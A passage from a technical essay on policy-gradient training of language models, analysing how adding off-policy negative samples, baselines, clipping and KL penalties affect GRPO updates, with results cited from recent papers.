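where $\mu$ is the policy that produced the samples, $r(y)$ is the reward and $V$ is an adjustable baseline. Lowering $V$ by $\delta$ adds $\delta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)]$ to the step. As both *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) point out, this is the gradient of supervised training on the older policy's responses. The term is zero when the two policies are equal and pulls the current policy back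 as it moves away. So a lower baseline does teach the model something here, but the lesson is to keep resembling its own recent output. It contains nothing about the added negative.

Arnal and colleagues show that the critical level for the baseline is the older policy's expected reward. In their simplified model, where each response has its own adjustable parameter, a baseline below that level leads to a policy that still gives several responses and earns at least as much as the older policy. With a baseline at or above that level, the policy usually collapses onto a single response, which may not be the best one. In a simulated bandit with 100 actions, the number of actions in use fell abruptly to one when the baseline crossed this level, at about 0.54.

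They then trained language models on competition-style mathematics, with eight responses per prompt and rewards of 1 and −1. They updated the policy that generated the samples only every 250 steps. All seven runs of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when the baseline was the group's mean. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training stable. Lowering it much further slowed learning, so the best setting was just below the mean.

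An added negative can produce a shift of about this size. If four of the eight responses are correct, the mean is 0, and one more failure lowers it by 0.11. This is the best case for the lower baseline helping on its own, but subtracting a constant from the mean would lower the baseline just as much without any negative sample. The benefit also varies by benchmark. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) tested AsymRE separately on stale data and got an average of 48.4 over seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4 for GRPO. AsymRE scored higher on four of them, including MATH-500 (79.2 against 70.2), and lower on the other three, which use problems from the AMC and AIME competitions.

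Unlike AsymRE, GRPO uses importance ratios. Weighting each token by its ratio turns an average over the old policy's next tokens into an average over the current policy's, so the upward push that a lower baseline gives every token cancels again. Clipping makes this cancellation incomplete, because it removes the push from tokens whose probability has risen by more than 20% but not from those whose probability has fallen. The remaining push moves the probabilities back toward the old policy's, as AsymRE's imitation term does.

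GRPO's factor $1/|y_i|$, which divides each response's contribution by its length, spoils the cancellation even on fresh samples. If the added negative raises every advantage by $c$, the average effect is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{c}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]=c\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac1{|y|}\Big]$$

The average of $1/|y|$ rises as responses get shorter, so the lower baseline works like a small bonus for short responses. Dr. GRPO removes the length factor, which also removes this side effect.

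### Division by the standard deviation

The standard deviation depends on every reward in the group, including the response's own, so dividing by it can also change the expected update. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, several common ways of computing advantages each maximize some increasing function of the solve rate $p$, the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. For any one prompt, their expected updates therefore all point in the direction that raises $p$ and differ only in the weight they give that prompt.

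The weights for groups of eight follow from the GRPO advantages and the probability of each possible number of correct answers. A weight of 2 means the average update is $2\,\nabla_\theta p$.

| Solve rate | GRPO | One zero added to every group | One zero added to saturated groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.47 | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| 50% | 1.86 | 1.88 | 1.86 |
| 95% | 2.47 | 2.14 | 2.72 |

Adding a zero to every group moves weight from easy prompts to hard ones. Saturated groups now contribute, but in groups with a single failure, the penalty for that failure shrinks from 2.65 to 1.87. At a 95% solve rate, the smaller penalty outweighs the contribution from saturated groups. Adding the zero only to saturated groups avoids this reduction and gives easy prompts about 10% more weight. Because the zero's presence then depends on the sampled responses, it changes the expected update as well as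 adding noise. If all eight answers are correct on a prompt the policy sometimes fails, reinforcing them raises the solve rate. If the policy never fails the prompt, the expected update is zero and only the drift remains.

(Discarding groups also makes the baseline depend on the responses. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that among the groups with mixed results, correct answers to hard prompts get advantages that are too small on average, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct this.)

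With graded rewards, such as a judge's scores for the cook, dividing by the standard deviation can also change the direction of the average update. Each response's reward affects the standard deviation it is divided by, so the formula in effect distorts the judge's scale. Adding a negative sample with a reward far below the others makes the standard deviation depend less on the ordinary rewards, which should reduce this distortion.

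### Rewards without text

The virtual rewards that He and colleagues add to groups with equal rewards don't correspond to any generated responses. The method adds them only when the share of such groups in the batch exceeds a threshold, initially 0.5, and adds more as that share grows. When slightly more than half of the groups have equal rewards, a group of eight gets six virtual rewards. In an all-correct group, these are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and each real response gets an advantage of +0.73. In an all-wrong group, they are evenly spaced between 0 and 0.1, and each real response gets −0.73. The two advantages have the same magnitude because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so the choice of 0.1 has little effect.

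He and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the gradient, and argue that a biased update is better than none. They tested the two cases separately on a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs of each version:

| Groups that receive virtual rewards | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 58.6% |
| All-correct only | 60.8% |
| All-wrong only | 63.2% |
| Both | 67.2% |

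Only the all-correct row corresponds to adding negatives. Its gain of 2.2 points is modest next to a spread of about 1.5 points between runs, and learning from failed groups helped more. The comparison with GRPO also calls for caution. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems, the same model scored 80.2% before any reinforcement learning, 49.8% after GRPO and 59.3% after the full method. Part of the method's advantage was therefore that it lowered the score less than GRPO did, and a better-tuned GRPO run might have left less room for improvement.

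*NGRPO* adds a virtual top reward that raises the mean of every group, the opposite of what adding a negative does. Its stated aim is to learn from problems the model always fails. But a problem with a 5% solve rate gets a weight of 2.14, less than GRPO's 2.47, by the calculation above with successes and failures exchanged. The all-wrong groups add some weight, but the advantage of a lone success among eight falls from 2.65 to 1.87, which reduces the weight by more.

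NGRPO still did better than GRPO in its tests. On the 2025 AIME competition, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with NGRPO solved 10.9% of problems on a single attempt, against 10.0% with GRPO. With 256 attempts per problem, the figures were 60% and 53%, a difference of two problems out of 30. NGRPO also kept responses more varied during training. This fits Chung and colleagues' finding that a high baseline discourages the responses a policy has just sampled, which leads it to sample others. The virtual reward may not account for the whole result, because NGRPO also limits decreases in probability more tightly than increases to keep the extra negative pressure from destabilizing training. If the virtual reward does explain the greater variety, a negative sample added only for its effect on the group's statistics should make responses less varied.

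### Subtracting the reward of a reference response

A method with a similar description behaves quite differently. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sample several responses to each prompt from the model before reinforcement learning and store the rewards. During training they subtract the average of these rewards from each new response's reward, so the result is positive only when the new response scores above the earlier average for that prompt.

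Within a group, this subtraction has no effect. If $c$ is the stored average for the prompt, then

$$(R_i-c)-\frac1n\sum_j(R_j-c)=R_i-\mu$$

The standard deviation doesn't change either, so every GRPO advantage stays the same. In the ship's cook example, subtracting the generic response's reward of 0.1 from all six rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. Counting that 0.1 as a seventh reward lowers the mean and changes the sign of some advantages.

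Shen and colleagues used PPO, which has no group mean to cancel the constant. Subtracting it therefore removes differences between prompts that PPO's value network would otherwise have to learn. The subtraction also affects the scale of the rewards, which their implementation divides by a running standard deviation. In evaluations combining GPT-4 and human verdicts, their seven-billion-parameter model beat plain PPO on helpfulness in 58% of comparisons and lost in 35%. With GPT-4 as the only judge, 69% of the same comparisons were ties, 21% were wins and 11% were losses.

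They also say the subtraction encourages improvement over the stored responses and reduces the influence of prompts where the reward model is unreliable. Their theorem concerns the average size of the adjusted reward for a prompt. A policy gradient depends on how rewards differ between responses to that prompt, and subtracting the same number from all of them does not change those differences. A rule that gave 1 to responses better than the reference and 0 to the rest would change them, and subtracting the group mean would not remove its effect.

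## What pushing down an off-policy sample does

In statistics-only use, the added negative affects the update only through its reward, and on average that effect nearly cancels. In full use, the gradient also makes the negative's text, the polite list of dinner ideas, less likely as a reply from the ship's cook, and this effect doesn't average out.

### A second objective

Let $q$ be the distribution that the added response $a$ comes from, for example the model's own distribution without the cook's description. Take $n$ ordinary responses with mean reward $m$ and one negative with a fixed reward $r_a$, and leave out the division by the standard deviation. The negative's advantage is $-\frac{n}{n+1}(m-r_a)$, and it multiplies $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$. If $a$ came from the policy, this gradient would average to zero. But it comes from $q$, so the average is

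$$\mathbb E_{a\sim q}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\big]=-\nabla_\theta H(q,\pi_\theta),\qquad H(q,\pi_\theta)=-\sum_a q(a)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$$

$H(q,\pi_\theta)$ is the cross-entropy from $q$ to the policy. It is large when the policy gives low probability to the responses that $q$ produces. Together with the ordinary responses, the expected update is

$$\mathbb E[g]=\frac{n}{(n+1)^2}\Big[\,n\,\nabla_\theta J+(J-r_a)\,\nabla_\theta H(q,\pi_\theta)\Big]$$

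The first term raises the expected reward $J$, as before. The second raises the cross-entropy, which moves the policy away from $q$. With six attempts whose rewards average 0.75 and a negative sample with reward 0.1, the two gradients have coefficients of 0.73 and 0.08. The second term can have a large effect despite its small coefficient, because the cross-entropy sums over every token of the response and can reach the hundreds, while the reward lies between 0 and 1.

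Unlike the reward, the cross-entropy $H$ has no maximum. If $q$ sometimes produces the list of dinner ideas, $H$ grows without limit as the policy's probability for that list approaches zero. Reducing the probability from one in a million to one in a billion still improves the objective, although it makes no practical difference to what the model says.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same problem in training on a fixed set of good and bad responses. The objective's term for bad responses has no upper bound, so training can drive the model's parameters to extremes and ruin its output.

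*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* offers a justification for putting such responses in the group anyway. Suppose each step aims for the policy that maximizes reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_t$. For any two responses, that ideal policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}+\frac{r_1-r_2}{\tau}$$

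Penalizing the squared violation of this condition for every pair in the group and taking one gradient step gives the usual policy gradient with the group mean as baseline. The derivation does not depend on where the responses came from.

It doesn't guarantee a good outcome, though. Each step targets a finite shift, but the next step targets the same shift again, starting from the new policy. An attempt with reward 0.75 should gain $0.65/\tau$ in log-odds over the generic response at every step, however large the gap already is.

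The mix of responses in the data can also lead training to the wrong answer. In an example with three actions, the rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1, and the actions make up 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 of the data. The mean reward is 0.58, so the second action gets a total push of $0.6\times0.22=0.132$ while the best action gets only $0.1\times0.42=0.042$, and the policy converges to the second-best action.

### Why the push need not fade

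When a policy is trained on its own mistakes, the push against them weakens as they become rare. Suppose it has two possible answers and gives the generic one with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Each push against that answer lowers $\theta$ in proportion to $1-p$. If the push happens only when the policy samples the answer, its average size is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at $p=0.5$ to 0.0099 at $p=0.01$. If training supplies the answer every time, the push stays proportional to $1-p$, which rises from 0.5 to 0.99 over the same range.

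When a policy learns from its own errors, the updates against a mistake stop once the model consistently avoids it. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) count this among the strengths of such learning in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. The updates against an added negative don't stop this way, because it appears in the group whether or not the policy would ever have produced it.

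The negative's GRPO advantage also persists. As the policy's own rewards converge, it approaches $-\sqrt{N-1}$, or about −2.45 in a group of seven. The other six samples then have equal advantages, and their gradient contributions cancel on average if the samples are fresh, which leaves an expected update of $0.35\,\nabla_\theta H(q,\pi_\theta)$. On a prompt the model has mastered, the only average effect of training is to move the model further from the generic response.

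Dr. GRPO has the same problem on a different scale. Its advantage for the negative sample is $-\frac67(m-r_a)$, which grows in magnitude as the policy's own attempts improve.

### Which probability goes in the denominator

Training is meant to change how the model responds *with* the cook's description, so the numerator of GRPO's importance ratio for the added negative is clearly the current policy's probability of the response under that prompt. The denominator, the probability under the policy that produced the response, is less clear because the model wrote the response without the description.

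One choice is to rescore the response with the old policy under the training prompt. Every ratio then starts at 1, and the negative sample is pushed down at full strength. The ratio corrects only for gradient steps taken since the batch began, not for the difference between the two prompts, so the cross-entropy term remains.

The alternative is to use the probability with which the model actually generated the token, under the prompt without the description. This is a true importance ratio. Applied to whole responses and without clipping, it removes the new signal altogether when the advantage is constant:

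$$\sum_a q(a)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{q(a)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=0$$

GRPO computes a separate ratio for each token and clips it, which leads to a stranger result. Suppose the list opens with "Certainly", which has probability 0.50 without the cook's description and 0.05 with it. Later the list includes "stew", which has probability 0.05 without the description and 0.50 with it. The table shows the first push against each word's logit (the score that the model turns into a probability), in units of the size of the negative sample's advantage.

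| Denominator | "Certainly": ratio | "Certainly": push | "stew": ratio | "stew": push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, training prompt | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Old policy, prompt without the description | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 5.00 |
| The same, with the ratio capped at 1 and no clipping | 0.1 | 0.095 | 1 | 0.50 |

In the second row, clipping removes the push against "Certainly", a word that marks the generic style, because its ratio is below 0.8. It leaves the push against "stew", a word that suits the cook, at ten times its normal size. Words like "stew" are rare in generic responses, but when they occur they can dominate the update.

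A programmer may make this choice without noticing. Code that recomputes old probabilities under the training prompt follows the first row, while code that keeps the probabilities recorded during generation follows the second. Dropping the ratio gives the same first step as the first row, but it also removes the clipping that could limit later steps on the same batch.

### What clipping and the KL penalty limit

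If the old policy's probabilities are recomputed under the training prompt, clipping stops the push against a token once its probability has fallen by 20% within a batch. But each new batch resets the old policy to the current one, so every ratio starts at 1 again. A token that loses 20% of its probability in each of 100 batches ends up with about two ten-billionths of its original probability. If training takes only one gradient step per batch, the ratio is always 1 and clipping never acts.

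Clipping appears to matter more when the samples are stale. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* reports that, in tests on grade-school mathematics with stale samples, removing the importance ratios hardly changed the results, but also removing the rule that stops gradients outside the clipping range made training collapse. In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) removed both ratios and clipping while training on fresh samples. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then averaged 38.3% on five English mathematics benchmarks, slightly better than the 37.3% with GRPO. Neither set of experiments included responses written under a different prompt.

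The KL penalty does little to keep the policy from dropping responses that the reference model gives, because the divergence it uses barely increases when they disappear. Suppose the reference model gives generic answers half the time, and the policy gives them less and less often while scaling up everything else in proportion. The KL divergence from the policy to the reference approaches but never exceeds $\log2\approx0.69$, even as the cross-entropy grows without limit. With $\beta=0.04$, the penalty stays below 0.03.

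The token-by-token estimate in GRPO's objective can be much stricter if the code also applies it to the added response. It contains the term $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, which becomes very large when the policy makes a token much less likely than the reference does. For a token with ratio 1 and advantage $A$, the combined push on its log-probability is

$$A+\beta\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\Big)$$

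With $A=-2.45$ and $\beta=0.04$, this reaches zero when the token's probability is about $1/62$ of its reference value. So the penalty sets a low floor on each token's probability separately. Code that leaves the added response out of the penalty has no such floor, nor do the many set-ups that omit the penalty altogether.

### Tapering the push

Le Roux and colleagues propose a more direct fix, which they call TOPR. It gives good responses their full weight and multiplies the push against a bad response by

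$$\min\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{q(a)},\,1\Big)$$

where $q$ is the distribution that generated the data. As the bad response becomes less likely, the weight shrinks. Below the cap, training in effect lowers the probability itself instead of its logarithm, and a probability can't fall below zero. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this bounds the objective, whereas any fixed minimum weight on bad responses leaves it unbounded.

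In a test of TOPR, Llama 3 8B generated 16 solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems and was then trained on them in a single pass without a KL penalty. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, until most of the model's answers lacked the required final statement. PPO soon stopped improving because clipping removed most of the gradients. TOPR kept improving and did better than DPO. Training on correct solutions alone was stable but reached substantially lower accuracy.

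Incorrect solutions were useful in large numbers, and accuracy peaked when correct ones carried only 10–20% of the total weight. In a later experiment with repeated rounds of sampling, keeping one correct solution per problem and filling the rest of the batch with incorrect ones gave 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling.

The initial model made these mistakes under the same prompt, so every ratio began at 1. The ratio for a generic response can start much lower. If each of its 200 tokens is on average 10% less likely with the cook's description than without it, the response's ratio is $0.9^{200}$, or less than one in a billion. TOPR would barely push such a response down. This is safe, but it removes nearly all of the signal that full use was meant to add.

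### Where the removed probability goes

Pushing down one response raises the probability of others, but the added negative doesn't specify which. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a squeezing effect, in which pushing down a response concentrates probability on whatever was already most likely under the model. The paper uses this effect to explain why training with DPO for too long on off-policy data can make even the responses labeled as preferred less likely.

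Because a language model computes probabilities with a softmax, pushing down one token lowers its logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to its own current probability. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. The following example applies one step of size 1 against option D, which was already very unlikely.

| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
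| A | 0.600 | 0.680 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.252 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.068 |
| D (pushed down) | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

D had almost no probability to lose, so A's gain comes almost entirely from B and C, which may be good answers. In a full group, the update may also push up B and C, but only if the policy sampled them.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that squeezing is stronger when the rejected response is already improbable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, associates squeezing with "easy negatives", which the model already ranks far below the preferred response. Unlike GRPO, DPO reduces its updates as the gap between the two responses grows, but often not enough to prevent squeezing. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore proposes weakening the gradient where the rejected response has very low probability.

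The one-step calculation may not predict a whole training run. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether updates during training moved a model towards the responses it gave at the end. They consistently did when training only pushed responses down. In PPO and GRPO, the negative updates worked against the positive ones and didn't move the model towards any stable target, which fits the idea that they help keep the policy exploring. But the GRPO negatives in that analysis were the policy's own low-scoring responses, which are less likely to be improbable under the policy than an added negative is.

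### When correct answers lose probability

Negatives that closely resemble good responses cause a different problem, in which training on a group barely raises the probability of its correct responses, or even lowers it. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this Lazy Likelihood Displacement in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*.

One experiment isolated this effect by sampling eight responses to each mathematics question and keeping the questions with both correct and incorrect answers. For each question, it restored the original model, made a single GRPO update, and measured the change in the average log-probability of the correct responses. It then repeated the update with all negative advantages set to zero. Across three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, many correct responses gained little probability under the standard update,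 and in one model a significant share lost probability. Without the negative advantages, many of these gains were several times larger. In one model, however, removing them made the gains smaller for some questions, so negative gradients can also help.

The smallest gains occurred where the incorrect responses were almost right. One question was how many odd primes are below 30. The incorrect solution lists the primes correctly but drops 29 at the end and answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO gives every token in that solution the same negative advantage, including those in the correct steps it shares with successful solutions.

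Deng and colleagues' remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), estimates how much penalizing each token of an incorrect response would lower the probability of the correct responses. It does this by comparing the model's internal representations and prediction errors at that token with those at tokens in the correct responses. Tokens whose estimate is above a threshold get a reduced penalty or none.

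| Model and training data | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Ins, MATH | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Ins, MATH | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaleR | 37.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 33.9% | 36.3% |

The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and all favor NTHR, but small tests strongly influence them. The three-billion-parameter model's gain comes mainly from the AMC competition, where its score rose from 35% to 47.5%, or five more problems out of 40. Its scores on two larger benchmarks fell. The single-update experiments are stronger evidence that the displacement occurs than these averages are that fixing it improves a model.

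An added negative carries a risk whether it is close to the model's own responses or far from them. The cook and the polite assistant may both tell the user to brown the onions first, in which case pushing down the assistant's version can also make the cook's less likely. If the assistant's wording is so different that the cook would never use it, pushing it down is more likely to cause squeezing.

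### Whether ordinary negatives help

Researchers also disagree about whether training needs to push down a policy's own failures. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO with RAFT, which samples several responses and trains only on the correct ones. An improved version of RAFT, with importance ratios and clipping, averaged 56.1% on three mathematics benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 56.3% for GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the improved version scored 27.6% and GRPO 28.4%. RAFT learned faster for about the first 100 iterations, but its responses quickly became less varied and GRPO overtook it.

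Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is essential. They trained three small models on 1,800 grade-school problems, with and without the negative advantages. The table gives average scores on the five English mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO, positive advantages only | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 25.6% | 17.0% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 20.1% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
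| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 37.3% | 35.7% | 36.0% |

The evidence that negative advantages are "essential" comes mostly from the smallest model, which collapsed into very short answers within 20 steps without them. The reward may have contributed, because it gave 0.1 for correct formatting even when the answer was wrong. In a group with no correct answers, a well-formatted wrong answer could therefore get a positive advantage. The two larger models lost between 0.3 and 1.6 points without negative advantages.

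Zhu and colleagues went to the other extreme and trained only on incorrect responses. Their seven-billion-parameter model had these scores on the MATH test:

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct responses only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Incorrect responses only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% |

Training only to push down incorrect responses achieved nearly all of GRPO's gain in single-attempt accuracy. It also preserved the variety that lets a model find a correct answer over many attempts, while training only on correct responses reduced that variety. Giving correct responses a tenth of their usual weight did best overall, with 76.6% accuracy on a single attempt and 96.7% over many attempts.

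*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in models already trained to reason at length. On four tests unlike the training data, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 64.7% whether it was trained on failures alone or on failures and successes together, and 61.3% when trained on successes alone.

The results are more compatible than the conclusions drawn from them. Training on successes alone can come close to GRPO on single-attempt accuracy, at least for a while, but it narrows the range of answers. This is also relevant to statistics-only use, which resembles training on successes alone when a saturated or tight group leaves only positive advantages.

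The case for full use is weaker than these results might suggest, because every negative in these experiments was a failure that the policy had produced under the training prompt. Pushing it down therefore corrected something the model did. Pushing down a generic response makes a similar correction only while the model still tends to slip into that style when given the cook's description.

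## Whether this is contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a model to raise the scores of good examples (positives) relative to bad ones (negatives). Tang and colleagues appeal to this idea for CRPO, where the group's advantages contrast the cook with the polite assistant without a separate contrastive loss. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update has a contrastive form. How much this form explains is less clear, especially when the negative comes from another prompt.

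### A definition by gradient

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, call a loss contrastive if its gradient has the form

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\mathbb E_{y^+\sim D^+}\sum_t c^+_t\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y^+_t\mid x,y^+_{<t})-\mathbb E_{y^-\sim D^-}\sum_t c^-_t\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y^-_t\mid x,y^-_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the distributions of positive and negative responses to the prompt $x$, and $c^+_t$ and $c^-_t$ are weights on individual tokens. Lowering the loss makes responses from $D^+$ more likely and responses from $D^-$ less likely.

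The definition is broad because it lets whoever designs the loss choose the weights. For example, REINFORCE with a constant baseline of 0.5 never compares two responses with each other, but it meets the definition when rewards are 1 and 0 because it gives correct responses a weight of +0.5 and wrong ones a weight of −0.5.

### GRPO as a difference of two averages

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the $G$ responses in a group is correct. With binary rewards, the GRPO advantage is $A_+=\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a correct response and $A_-=-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for an incorrect one.

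Let $u_i$ be the score of response $i$, meaning the average of its tokens' clipped importance ratios. Without the KL penalty, GRPO maximizes $\frac1G\sum_iA_iu_i$. All correct responses share one advantage and all wrong responses share the other, so the sum splits into two averages:

$$\frac1G\sum_iA_iu_i=p\,A_+\,\bar u_++(1-p)\,A_-\,\bar u_-$$

Both coefficients have the same size, since $p\,A_+=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and $(1-p)\,A_-=-\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This leaves

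$$\mathcal J=\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big(\bar u_+-\bar u_-\big)$$

This is Bay and Yearick's one-line update again, written as an objective with scores in place of gradients.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had already derived this form, with the old policy's solve rate in place of the group's fraction. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, rewrite the difference as an average over all pairs of a correct and a wrong response:

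$$\bar u_+-\bar u_-=\frac1{G_+G_-}\sum_{i=1}^{G_+}\sum_{j=1}^{G_-}\big(u^+_i-u^-_j\big)$$

The pairs are only notational, because each term splits into a part for the correct response and a part for the wrong one. Li, Lan and Qi regard this as a missed opportunity. Their method, bilateral context conditioning, puts the group's wrong answers into the prompt when computing the probability of a correct answer, and vice versa. It improved scores by 0.3 to 1.9 points on four mathematics benchmarks with two small models.

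For samples from the policy itself, the contrast also has a simpler description. Let $p$ now be the policy's true solve rate, and leave aside clipping and the length factor. The average gradient over correct responses is the gradient of the log-probability of being correct, and likewise for wrong ones:

$$\mathbb E[\bar s_+]=\nabla_\theta\log p=\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p},\qquad \mathbb E[\bar s_-]=\nabla_\theta\log(1-p)=-\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{1-p}$$

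On average, pushing correct responses up moves the policy in the same direction as pushing wrong ones down. In a large group, GRPO's average update is the difference between the mean log-probability gradients of correct and wrong responses, multiplied by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This equals $\nabla_\theta p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, so the same average update can be described as contrasting right answers with wrong ones or as raising the solve rate $p$. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* identifies this arcsine as GRPO's objective without referring to contrast.

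### Two responses instead of sixteen

Wu and colleagues argue that groups work because they pair good responses with bad ones, and that an accurate estimate of the expected reward matters less. They treat the negative gradient as a control variate, a quantity that fluctuates together with the one of interest, so that subtracting it cancels noise. If $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of a correct and a wrong response, then

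$$\mathrm{Var}(g^+-c\,g^-)=\mathrm{Var}(g^+)+c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g^-)-2c\,\mathrm{Cov}(g^+,g^-)$$

The variance falls if the covariance is positive and $c$ is below $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g^+,g^-)/\mathrm{Var}(g^-)$. With the best $c$, the variance is $1-\rho^2$ times the original, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $g^+$ and $g^-$. Wu and colleagues expect a positive correlation because the same model writes both responses to the same prompt, but they don't measure it.

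GRPO fixes $c$ at 1, so if the two gradients have equal variance, the subtraction reduces variance only when their correlation exceeds 0.5. A correlation of 0.8 would cut the variance to 40% of its value without the subtraction, while a correlation of 0.2 would raise it to 160%.

The control-variate argument is weak even for ordinary GRPO. For a fixed prompt, the correct and wrong responses are independent draws, so their gradients have zero covariance, and any positive covariance has to come from differences between prompts. But the formulas above show that the two average gradients point in opposite directions on each prompt, which tends to make the covariance across prompts negative.

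The accompanying experiment is more useful. Wu and colleagues cut the group to two responses. If exactly one is correct, the correct response gets an advantage of +1 and the incorrect one gets −1. If both are correct or both are wrong, the pair provides no training signal.

They trained three mathematics models on the MATH dataset, and two of them also on 7,500 problems from the DAPO training set. The table gives single-attempt accuracy averaged over five benchmarks: MATH-500, AMC 2023, Minerva Math, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench.

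| Model and training data | Before training | 2 responses | 16 responses | Hours, 2 and 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 and 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 and 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 and 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 and 13.3 |
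| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 and 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues report that pairs kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, while using 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. The share is 97.4% on the single-attempt scores in the table, and about 94% when measured as improvement over the untrained models. Pairs also worked on geometry problems with diagrams and on code generation.

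This is a real saving, but it doesn't favor the contrastive explanation over others. With two responses per group, GRPO's advantages are the same as those of RLOO, which gives an unbiased policy gradient at any group size. A correct response gets +1 only when its partner is wrong, so its average advantage is $1-p$, and a wrong response averages $-p$, as Wu and colleagues themselves prove. A perfectly accurate baseline would give these same values.

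The batch also compensated for the small groups. Each update used 512 responses, either two for each of 256 prompts or 16 for each of 32, so much of the noise within each pair could average out across prompts. The learning rate for pairs was eight times as high as for groups of 16.

Using pairs wastes many responses, because only a fraction $2p(1-p)$ of pairs contain one correct and one incorrect response, where $p$ is the solve rate. That fraction is half at a solve rate of 50% and under 10% at 95%. In a longer run, Wu and colleagues replaced the discarded pairs with new ones and got better results than with groups of 16, still in less time.

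### Whether GRPO is DPO

The subtitle of *It Takes Two* is "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO". DPO's gradient has the contrastive form too, but with a different weight:

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\,\operatorname{sigmoid}(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)\big]$$

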